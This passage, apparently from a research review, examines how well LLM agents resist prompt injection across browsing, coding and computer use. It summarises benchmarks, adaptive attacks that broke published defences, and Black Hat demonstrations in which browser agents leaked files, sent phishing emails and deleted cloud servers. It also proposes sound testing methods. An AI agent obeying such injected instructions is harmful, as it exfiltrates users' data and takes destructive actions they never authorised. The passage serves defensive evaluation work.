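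Wording can also make an attack resemble the user's request. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, a command to replace the answer succeeded 18 to 30 percentage points more often against Qwen when it repeated the user's question than when it was generic. Saban considered a related explanation for the zero attack success rate in browsing, that current models stick closely to their task and ignore unrelated content. But Saban thought the wording of the attacks mattered more.

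Resemblance could also explain Kao and colleagues' results. Installing software involves many typed commands and hardly any email, so an instruction to email a file looks out of place whatever the model's training covered. Testing the same two instructions while the agent was answering email would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent still resisted the email instruction far more often than the typed command, uneven training would be the better explanation.

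The resemblance between attacks and ordinary work may be a lasting problem for coding agents. They routinely run commands and move files, and an attacker can cause many kinds of harm through similar commands. An agent that only summarises pages has far fewer ordinary actions for an attacker to imitate.

### Safeguards attached to one product

If a gap in robustness exists only because one product has a safeguard the other lacks, the gap should disappear when testers remove the safeguard or add it to the other product.

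Cao and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use system, which had a built-in defence layer, and browser agents, which did not. Their table can't show how much the layer contributed, because the two kinds of agent also had different test cases and different access to files. With Sonnet 3.7, the layer seemed to help on Amazon, where pop-ups succeeded 31.7% of the time against the computer-use system and every time against the browser agents. Cao and colleagues credit the defences for this difference. But success rates in email were almost equal, and on Messenger the attacks succeeded more often against the computer-use system (46.2%) than against the browser agents (16.7%).

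In the same study, adding a warning to the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others.

A restriction outside the model can make a vulnerable agent look robust. When Kao and colleagues tested OpenDevin, a coding agent, it found a private file and issued the correct command to send it out. The attack failed only because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. A tester who recorded only whether the file had left would have concluded that the model resisted the attack, but the same model could leak the file in a product without the sandbox.

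Safeguards can't explain every gap in robustness between surfaces. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, attacks succeeded at a far higher rate in browsing than in coding.

### Unequal effort by attackers

A surface can also look safe because nobody has attacked it hard enough. In that case, the gap between two surfaces should shrink or reverse when attackers put equal effort into both. Anthropic's coding results for Opus 5 changed this way when the attacker became stronger.

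Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the attacker's effort under more controlled conditions. They let the attacker try up to eight different commands on each document, starting with those that had worked best on a separate set, and counted the attack as successful if any command worked.

With one try, the extra-line command succeeded against Qwen 37 percentage points less often in images than in text. With eight tries, the gap was only 3 points. Gemini's gap for the same command also mostly closed, but GPT-5-nano remained more robust to images than to text for every command and number of tries.

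More effort therefore removed most of the difference for two models but not for the third. A single try per surface would not have shown which model had the lasting advantage. Dziemian and colleagues' competition also suggests that effort is only part of the explanation. Success rates differed between surfaces even with a shared pool of attackers, although the attackers may not have worked equally hard on each surface.

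### A limit on error in a new domain

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) presents a general result about when a rule learned in one setting will work in another. It gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new. For agents, the rule could determine which instructions the agent follows and which it ignores, and the two settings could be browsing and coding.

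The theorem concerns a rule *h* from some class *H* of possible rules. It states that

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

The left side, ε_T(*h*), is the rule's error in the new domain T, the share of inputs it gets wrong. The right side has three terms.

- **ε_S(*h*)** is its error in the old domain S. Training on hostile web pages can reduce this term.
- ***d*(S, T)** measures the distance between the domains. For any two rules in *H*, we can compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces, so half of it lies between 0 and 1.
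- **λ** is the combined error of the best single rule for both domains, found by adding its error in S to its error in T. If no rule in *H* works well in both, λ is large.

The proof compares *h* with that best single rule, *h*\*. The error of *h* in T is at most the error of *h*\* in T plus the share of inputs in T on which the two rules disagree. That share exceeds the corresponding share in S by at most ½*d*, by the definition of distance. The rules can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share in S is at most the sum of their errors in S. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

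As an invented example, if a rule gets 1% of browsing inputs wrong, half the distance between browsing and coding is 30%, and λ is 4%, the bound guarantees an error of at most 35% in coding. The true error could be anywhere from 0% to 35%, so a loose bound doesn't predict failure, though it can't rule it out.

For real agents, the bound would probably be too loose to use. Ben-David and colleagues estimate distance from samples, in effect by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and their full theorem adds a term for sampling error. Web pages and program files are very easy to tell apart, so with a flexible enough class of rules, half the distance would be close to 100% and the bound would allow any error rate. Training can still carry over in such a case, as it did with SecAlign++, whose training examples contained no tools.

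The guarantee is weaker still against an attacker, because the errors in the theorem are averages over inputs drawn at random from each domain, and an attacker looks for inputs that the rule gets wrong. A rule that fails on one coding input in 1,000 has an average error of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds such an input can use it every time. The theorem still holds if T means the inputs that the attacker will choose, but a tester can't sample those in advance, and an adaptive attacker keeps changing them. A distance measured on ordinary inputs therefore can't be used to bound the rule's error under attack.

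The bound still helps separate the causes. Differences in form add to the distance between domains, while content whose authority to give instructions is unclear can raise λ. For example, if one coding input in ten looks the same whether it is honest or hostile, and half of those are hostile, any rule based only on the input will misclassify half of them. Its error in coding will therefore be at least 5%, however much it is trained.

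### Authority that the text may not show

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that this kind of ambiguity affects agent safety in general. A defamatory paragraph is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise the harm in the text. But the same command to delete an account is fine if the user authorised it and harmful if the instruction came from a stranger's web page.

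They write *A* for the authority the user granted and auth(*a*) for the authority an action *a* uses. A safe action has to meet three conditions:

- it accomplishes what the user wants;
- auth(*a*) lies within *A*;
- the agent isn't obeying a malicious request or an injected instruction.

A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied can miss the second condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent uses a tool with access to the whole account. It gets a good score for completing the task, even though it used more authority than the user gave it.

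Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the model never sees what authority the user granted. They argue that training can teach it only the outward features of attacks, such as typical words. That would explain failures on new surfaces, where attacks look different and the same action may need different permission. In one study they cite, a single word associated with attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. In another, models trained to resist injection failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Li and Zhao propose that software outside the model check each action against the user's permissions, an approach related to CaMeL.

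Li and Zhao are right that a command alone doesn't show who authorised it, but that doesn't mean the model's input lacks this information. The input usually includes the user's request, and the harness can label which text came from a tool. If a user asks for a summary of a page, the agent has good reason not to upload files, even if the user never forbids it. A model can learn to use such context, and Li and Zhao themselves list how much authority can be inferred as an open problem.

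One of the paper's own examples also counts against the strong version of its claim. A model trained to resist injection deleted accounts in response to hostile requests 78% of the time, whereas the original model refused. This shows, as the paper argues, that safety training can backfire. But the original model had no outside check either, so its training must have given it some ability to recognise an unauthorised deletion.

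To test the effect of permission, Liu and colleagues kept each page the same and changed only whether the user allowed or prohibited the operation requested there. Gemini obeyed few of the commands in images when the user prohibited them and all of them when the user gave permission. Models can therefore act on a user's permission or prohibition when it is stated. It is harder when the user has said nothing relevant, for example about whether an address in a setup document belongs to a trusted service. Someone has to supply that information whether the check is in the model or in the harness.

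Even with the user's stated permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly all the commands in text but far fewer of the same commands in images.

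## What happens when one agent works on several surfaces at once?

Many products combine several surfaces in one agent. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw may use email, the web and a terminal for a single request, so hostile text can enter on one surface and cause harm on another. Separate tests of browsing and coding can both miss such an attack, because the browsing test may end at the web page and the coding test may start in the repository.

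Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following advice on a forum. The agent opens the discussion in a browser, where a stranger has added a harmful step to the real instructions. The stranger's text is still in the prompt when the agent switches to the terminal and runs a command that deletes a system file. The stranger needed only a forum account, because the agent already had access to the computer. Stealing a file takes one more switch between surfaces, since the agent has to find the file on the computer and then send it out over the web.

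### From a web page to the operating system

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests paths like these. Its agents operate a virtual computer whose browser connects to copies of a web forum, a chat program and a file-sharing service. The attacker can post text only where an ordinary user could. The test combines nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 attacker goals. Each combination comes in four wordings, for a total of 864 cases.

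In the main experiment, the agent starts on the page with the hostile text, so an agent that can't find the page doesn't pass as robust. The text presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, which assumes that the attacker has guessed the task correctly. Each case runs three times, and the attack counts as successful if any run achieves the goal. A language model also judges whether the agent tried to achieve it.

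| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent attempted the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 74.4% |
| Operator, inattentive user | 30.9% | 47.8% |
| Operator, attentive user | 7.6% | 14.1% |

OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user for approval before critical actions and when it suspects an injection. The 7.6% rate applies if the user stops the attack whenever Operator asks. If the user approves everything, the rate is about four times as high.

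The gap between attempts and successes was widest for theft. No agent stole a file through the forum or the file store, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of cases on the forum and 73% on the file store. In the chat program, it tried every time and succeeded in 30% of cases. Liao and colleagues point out that chat programs are designed for sending data, which takes less work there than on the other two services. The second crossing therefore protected users mainly because the agents weren't skilled enough to complete it.

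Newer models have more of that skill. The researchers later took 50 of the cases where attacks had worked best and made the agents find the hostile page themselves.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent got lost or failed to finish | Agent ignored or identified the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 5 | 2 |
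| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

Sonnet 4.5 also stopped abruptly in ten cases, and its published outcomes add up to only 47. Attacks succeeded equally often against Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Most of the attacks that failed against Sonnet 3.7 did so because it couldn't complete the work, whereas Opus 4.6 recognised half of the attacks and carried out all the others. Becoming more skilled would therefore make Sonnet 3.7 more dangerous but could hardly make Opus 4.6 worse on these cases.

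The 83% for Opus 4.5 is far above the 0.5% of attempts that succeeded against it in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, where it was the most robust model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Liao and colleagues picked cases that were known to work on other agents. The hostile text was also in instructions that the agent had reason to follow, which may matter as much as the crossing between surfaces. Liao and colleagues' study didn't include a matched condition in which the same text leads to harm on the web page itself, so we can't tell from it how much crossing between surfaces adds.

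Later attacks still succeeded. On the 24 cases in a forum scenario from the same test, *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) succeeded within three attempts in 16.67% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 66.67% against Qwen3.5-Plus. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked files, services and permissions after the attacks to see whether the operating system had been compromised. With up to ten attempts per case, its adaptive attacker succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 4% and 0% for the fixed, handwritten text that came with the benchmark.

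### The rule that keeps websites apart

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one website from reading or changing a page from another. If a user has a bank's site and a hostile site open, the hostile site can't read the user's balance. But an agent built into the browser may be able to read both pages, because users want it to combine information from several pages. If the hostile site can get the agent to pass on what it reads, the policy no longer protects the bank's page.

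In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave seven browser agents a set of test pages and recorded what each agent could reach and do (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). Some of the pages contained a frame, an area that displays content from a different website. Many advertisements appear in frames. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in its Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

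| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into pages for the user | Obeyed a page in a simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
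| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents can read another site's content and type it somewhere else, so a successful injection can make them steal that content. On Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got a page to steal content from a frame inside it, and a frame to steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because sites with private data usually refuse to appear in other sites' frames, but many pages carry advertisements in frames.

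They found no working injection for the other three, but didn't try to develop a sophisticated one. Their simple test also made the attack easier, because the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The study is therefore good evidence of what these agents could reach in early 2026, but it does not measure how often an attacker would succeed.

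### Five browser products at Black Hat

Working injections followed in August 2026, when researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five browser products at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media reported what the agents then did:

| Product | Harm the researchers caused |
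|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Took over the user's computer; stole passwords from the 1Password password manager |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | Opened a malicious website that ran malware in the background |
| Claude browser extension | Sent phishing emails; added files to the user's Google Drive |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Made private code repositories public |
| Google Chrome with Gemini | Deleted rented cloud servers |

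The attack on Comet spread furthest beyond the surface where it began. A calendar invitation let an attacker take control of the whole computer in about five seconds, because Comet could read and write local files. Zenity Labs had earlier documented a related attack in which an invitation caused Comet to leak files from the user's machine.

Harm also spread between web services. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden text on the sign-up page directed Atlas to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it invited every contact to sign up. WhatsApp itself had no flaw. In another experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but they didn't stop it when the researchers had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete the purchase, and the assistant did.

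The fixes were uneven. Perplexity closed the route to local files. Of the five companies, only Google fixed everything the researchers had reported to it, according to SC Media. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, though it was already retiring the product.

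SC Media and Gulf News disagree about which product did best. SC Media favours Chrome with Gemini, because the researchers couldn't get it to touch local files and struggled to send it to a malicious address. Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. Both could be right if Atlas was harder to persuade and Gemini could do less once persuaded. The demonstrations can't settle the question because they show only that attacks can work, not how often they do. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness and the model both affect a web agent's security, which is a reason to test the whole product.

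### Why an average over surfaces misleads

When an agent works on several surfaces, an attacker can choose which one to target. Suppose injection attempts against product A succeed 1% of the time through coding, 1% through tool calling, 2% through computer use and 20% through browsing. Product B's success rate per attempt is 6% on all four surfaces, which is the same as product A's average.

| What the attacker does | Product A | Product B |
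|---|---|---|
| One attempt on a surface picked at random | 6% | 6% |
| One attempt on the weakest surface | 20% | 6% |
| One attempt on every surface | 23% | 22% |
| Ten attempts on the weakest surface | 89% | 46% |

The average describes only an attacker who picks a surface blindly. One who knows where A is weak does more than three times as well. An attacker who tries every surface does better still, because the attack fails only if all four attempts fail. If the surfaces' rates are *p*₁ to *p*₄ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

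1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

For A, this is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 23%. In practice, the attempts may not be independent. If the attacks that fail in browsing would also fail everywhere else, the chance across all four surfaces is the same 20% as for browsing alone. That is the minimum, because the overall chance can't be lower than the rate for the weakest surface.

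Anthropic's July results for Claude Mythos 5 show a similar pattern to A's. Its attack success rates in coding, computer use and browsing average about 10%, but under that test's conditions, an attacker who could plant text on a web page would have succeeded 29.7% of the time.

An attacker may not be able to reach every surface, since planting text in a private repository requires more access than sending a calendar invitation. The relevant surface is therefore the weakest one the attacker can reach.

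### Limiting what can cross

The calculation also assumes that a success on any surface gives the attacker what they want, but developers can prevent this. If text from the browser can never lead to an action on local files, an attacker who wants A's files has to use one of the other three surfaces. The best single attempt then succeeds 2% of the time, and an attacker who tries each of the three once succeeds about 4% of the time, even though the model is no harder to fool than before.

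In October 2025, Zenity Labs reported that Perplexity's Comet browser leaked local files. A first fix in January 2026 failed, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Perplexity then blocked the agent's access to local file addresses in the browser's code, and in February Zenity Labs confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Like CaMeL's separation of instructions from data, the block works whether or not the model detects an attack. But it covers only local files, so a hostile calendar invitation might still lead to harm in the user's online accounts.

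The damage done by the same attack also depends on what each product can access. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* describes how Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, steered five browser agents with one method, which worked only if the user had installed a malicious browser extension. In Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, he could extract email and whatever the agent displayed. In Comet, he could access the entire file system. In Chrome, he could access files, the camera and the microphone until Google fixed the flaw in January.

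A permission setting can undo such limits. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that another extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode.

Strict limits make an agent less useful. Firefox's agent receives only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it. That limits what an attacker can do, but the agent also can't fill in a form or compare two tabs. Google tries to keep Gemini more useful with a looser limit, restricting it to websites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether hostile text could influence the decision.

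Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents themselves. PulseAugur's *AI Agentic Browsers Violate Security Policy, New Guard Proposed* reports that a mechanism called SOPGuard already enforces the policy in the open-source browser BrowserOS with little effect on performance.

Separating pages and files isn't enough if the agent remembers what it read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier conversations when answering questions in a new tab. If a user once asked the agent to summarise a fake bank page that listed a false telephone number, the agent may give that number when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later. This attack needs no hostile instruction, so a model that resisted every injection could still pass the number on.

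## What evidence would justify a claim about several surfaces?

A developer can support a claim that an agent is robust in coding, browsing and computer use by testing it on all three surfaces, and the claim is then as reliable as those tests. If the developer has tested only coding, the claim about the other two is a prediction, and justifying it requires evidence that such predictions are usually right.

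In both cases, the developer should decide what the claim is before running the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, gives similar advice to outside testers. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells them to define precisely what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim from the results.

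### Level, ranking and improvement

Claims about level, ranking and improvement need different tests on the new surface.

| Claim about the new surface | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model's attack success rate (ASR) is under 5% there too | Tests of that model against an attacker built for the surface, with the upper confidence limit under 5% | A measured rate under 5% from a few dozen attempts |
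| Model A is more robust than model B there too | Tests of both models with equal attacker effort, and a difference too large to be chance | Separate tests of A and B by different attackers |
| The new version is more robust than the old one there too | Tests of both versions, with an attacker who adapts to each | Attacks developed only against the old version |

A claim about level is the most sensitive to the attacker's strength, because a stronger attacker can push any rate over the limit. A ranking of models can stay the same under a stronger attacker if attack success rates rise by about the same amount for every model, but this didn't always happen in Anthropic's coding tests.

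Testers need more than two or three models to show that rankings carry over in general. If robustness on two surfaces is unrelated, three models will still rank in the same order on both one time in six, and four models will do so one time in 24.

To support a claim that an improvement carried over from one surface to another, the developer also has to disclose which surfaces the training covered, because outsiders usually can't check whether it covered both.

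NIST, the US standards institute, says that people who test AI still need valid methods for ranking models and measuring improvement over time. It adds that many reports don't account for the uncertainty in their comparisons.

### A matched comparison of two surfaces

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is as robust in browsing as in coding. On both surfaces, the attacker wants to send a customer list to an outside address. The list is in the user's webmail in the browsing test and in a repository file in the coding test. The tester puts a unique marker in the list, runs the outside server, and counts the attack as successful if the marker arrives there.

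| What stays the same | In this example | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights and reasoning setting, with no fallback to another model | The test may compare two models |
| Attacker's goal | The customer list reaches the outside server | The model may find one goal easier to recognise as harmful |
| Number of attempts | 200 for each of 40 scenarios per surface | The surface with more attempts may look weaker |
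| Judge | A program that looks for the marker on the server | A stricter judge may make one surface look safer |
| Safeguards | Off for both surfaces, then on for both | The difference may come from a product's filter |

Keeping the judge the same across surfaces can be hard. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 32 of the 41 scenarios used both a program that checked the agent's actions and a language model that assessed its final message. Seven used only the program, and two used only the language model. Success was therefore harder in some scenarios than in others, which could affect a comparison between surfaces if the mix of judges differed between them.

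A language model used as a judge also needs checking, because an attack can mislead the judge as well as the agent. The International Network's guide recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

The attack text doesn't have to be the same on every surface. According to the guide, scoring should always be comparable, but the prompts used to get the best performance from a model may need to vary. The same reasoning applies to attacks. Sakib and colleagues could move identical text between two entry points because the agent's task and tools stayed the same. Text that makes sense in a code repository may make none on a shopping site, so using it on both would make browsing look safer than it is.

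The hostile document's purpose should stay the same, though, or vary separately from the surface. A tester could separate the effects of purpose and surface with four tests. The following results are invented.

| Where the hostile text is | Browsing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| In material the agent reads for information | 2% | 3% |
| In instructions the user asked the agent to follow | 41% | 38% |

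With these results, the surface would hardly matter, and a developer should concentrate on documents that give instructions. If the rates had instead been about 2% for both kinds of document in browsing and 40% for both in coding, the surface would matter rather than the document's purpose. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right cells (ordinary web pages and skill files) would get almost the same result with either set of rates.

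### Agents that can't do the task

Each test should also report the benign success rate. GPT-4o, an older model, completed none of the multi-step browser tasks in Saban's test. It kept clicking in the same place without typing anything or changing tabs. An attacker would have struggled to make that agent steal data, even if it had no resistance to hostile instructions.

An agent's inability to do a task can also raise its measured ASR. One of six attacks on GPT-4o counted as a success because the agent stopped before finishing its task, as the attacker intended, but GPT-4o would have failed the task even without the attack.

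Testers can deal with this by also calculating the ASR for only the tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Saban did this for the imitations of published attacks, which reduced the sample from 40 runs to 28 (18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10 with GPT-5.4). No attack succeeded in those runs, but the smaller sample is weaker evidence.

The agent must be able to carry out both the user's task and the attacker's goal. Testers can check this by having the user legitimately request the same kind of action the attacker wants, such as sending a harmless file to an approved address. If the agent can do this in coding but not in browsing, a lower attack success rate in browsing may only reflect its lack of skill.

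### An attacker for each surface

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading a test with a fixed list of attacks can be. It used attackers who adapted to each defence to retest 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

Their automated attackers repeatedly generate text, score how close each attempt came to succeeding, and use the best attempts to generate new ones. One version searches through variations written by a language model, and another uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

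| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | Restates the task after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
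| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

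RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses protect against prompt injection. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, so it isn't quite the same measure as the other figures.

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and for repeating the request when they used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. If a developer tested one of these defences with an adaptive attacker in tool calling and a fixed list of attacks in browsing, the results could differ by more than 90 percentage points even if both surfaces were equally weak.

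Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some cases, feedback that a real attacker might not get, such as a detector's confidence score. They were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was, so the study doesn't show that every real agent fails nine times in ten. They also tested eight of the 12 defences on AgentDojo and the rest on tasks without tools, so the study covers only one agentic surface.

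Automated attackers may not be enough either. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search-based attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of attacker, and telling the human ones what defences are in place.

Some evidence suggests that a tester can save effort by adapting attacks from one surface and reusing them on another. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's workspace suite. On other tasks from that suite, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for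 the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack suites, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them.

However, those four suites all test tool calling, and the strategies that worked best in Dziemian and colleagues' competition mostly differed between surfaces. A reused attack that succeeds on a new surface reveals a real weakness, but a failed one could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack doesn't suit the surface. It therefore makes sense to start with reused attacks and try other attacks if they fail.

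For a fair comparison, the attackers on each surface should have similar skill, computing power, feedback and practice. They should also practise on scenarios that aren't in the final test, as the red-teamers did with the workspace tasks.

If an attacker is so strong that nearly every attack succeeds on both surfaces, the results can't show which surface is weaker. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, as well as how much each attack cost to develop. Even if the attacker always breaks both surfaces eventually, one may take much longer to break than the other.

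Repeating attacks also shows how evenly the risk is spread. When NIST repeated attacks on five attacker goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%. Some attacks must have been much harder than others, which is a reason to report results for each goal. An average can also hide how much harm each goal would do, because it gives sending a harmless email the same weight as running a malicious program.

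### What zero successes can show

Even a well-designed test leaves uncertainty when it finds no successful attacks. If the true chance of success per attempt is *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5%, so

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

All 140 attack runs in Saban's browser test failed, which puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at 2.6%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.974^100), so the test doesn't rule out that a persistent attacker would very likely break the agent.

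The 140 runs also come from two models. A claim about one model should use only that model's runs, and the upper limits are then higher because there are fewer runs.

| Runs with no successful attack | Number of runs | Upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 140 | 2.6% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 4.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 6.2% | 99.8% |
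| Both models, imitations of published attacks on tasks they could complete | 28 | 12.3% | Over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, so the true rates may be much lower. But to show that an attacker with 100 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester would need a per-attempt limit of about 0.05%, which takes about 7,200 attempts with no successes.

The calculation accounts for chance in sampling attacks like the ones tested, but not for a better attacker. The upper limit of 4.4% for Sonnet 4.6 was valid for the attacks tested, but Anthropic's red-teamers later used stronger attacks and succeeded about half the time.

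It also assumes that attempts are independent, so many attempts on a few scenarios can make a result look more certain than it is. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.51% for coding, with a 95% interval from 2.41% to 2.62%. The interval is narrow because participants made so many attempts, but all of them were on the same 15 scenarios. A different 15 could easily have given a rate outside that interval.

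NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed benchmark from its expected performance on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. The expected performance on the wider set matters more for a claim about a whole surface. In Anthropic's July tests of Claude Opus 5, the attacker broke one of 14 computer-use scenarios. If those 14 were a random sample of computer-use scenarios, the 95% interval for the share the attacker could break would run from about 0.2% to 34%. Adding new scenarios would narrow that interval, but making another 1,000 attempts on the same 14 would hardly do so.

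Suppose a model passes its tests on three surfaces out of three, and a developer concludes that it would pass on nearly all surfaces. Even if the developer had drawn the three at random from all possible surfaces, the model could still fail on up to 63% of them. This is the one-sided 95% confidence limit on *f*, the share of surfaces where the model fails. It is the value at which the chance of three passes, (1 − *f*)^3, falls to 5%. Lowering this limit to 10% would take 29 passes in a row.

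In practice, developers tend to test surfaces that already have tests, and they may have trained their models on the same surfaces, so the tested surfaces aren't a random sample. There also aren't 29 clearly different surfaces to test. Counting passes therefore can't justify a claim about every surface. A developer who wants to make such a claim needs evidence that results on some surfaces predict results on others.

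### Forecasting the result on a new surface

The most direct way to get that evidence is to forecast how robust models will be on a new surface, then test them there. Researchers would test many models on, say, coding, tool calling and browsing. They would then publish a forecast of each model's robustness in computer use before anyone attacked the models there. Finally, they would run the computer-use tests and compare the results with the forecasts.

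Holding a surface back means developers haven't trained the models against injection there, and nobody has used its results to adjust the system prompts, safeguards or forecasting method. Computer use probably doesn't qualify for current commercial models, since developers already test for injection there. Researchers could instead build a new kind of environment after the models' release, or train their own models and leave one surface out of the training.

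Researchers should also compare the forecasts with a baseline that ignores how robust each model is. Suppose other models have an average ASR of 10% on the three tested surfaces and 20% in computer use. The baseline would predict 20% for a new model in computer use. If that model's rate on the tested surfaces is 5%, half the average, a forecast that assumes robustness carries over would predict 10%. An actual rate of 9% would support carrying over, and 22% would count against it. One model could match either forecast by luck, so researchers should compare the average errors over many models.

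This method needs other models' results on the held-out surface, because researchers can't otherwise know how difficult its tests are. They can leave out each model in turn and forecast its result from all the others. If no model has results on that surface yet, they can still forecast how the models will rank.

| Claim | Result that would count for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
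| Level carries over | Nearly all models under 5% on the tested surfaces are also under 5% on the new one | Many of those models are over 5% on the new surface |
| Ranking carries over | Far fewer than half of the pairs of models change order | About half of the pairs change order |
| Improvement carries over | Models trained against attacks on the tested surfaces also improve on the new one, by a similar proportion | They improve only on the surfaces in their training |

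Some results would not show whether robustness carries over. If every model scored close to zero or close to 100% on the new surface, the test would be too easy or too hard to rank them. Testing only a few models could also leave the question open. With 13 models, a correlation between two surfaces has to be at least about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.36 for 30 models.

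The models should also come from many developers, because models from one company often share training methods and may succeed or fail together. Ten versions of Claude would be much weaker evidence than ten models from ten companies.

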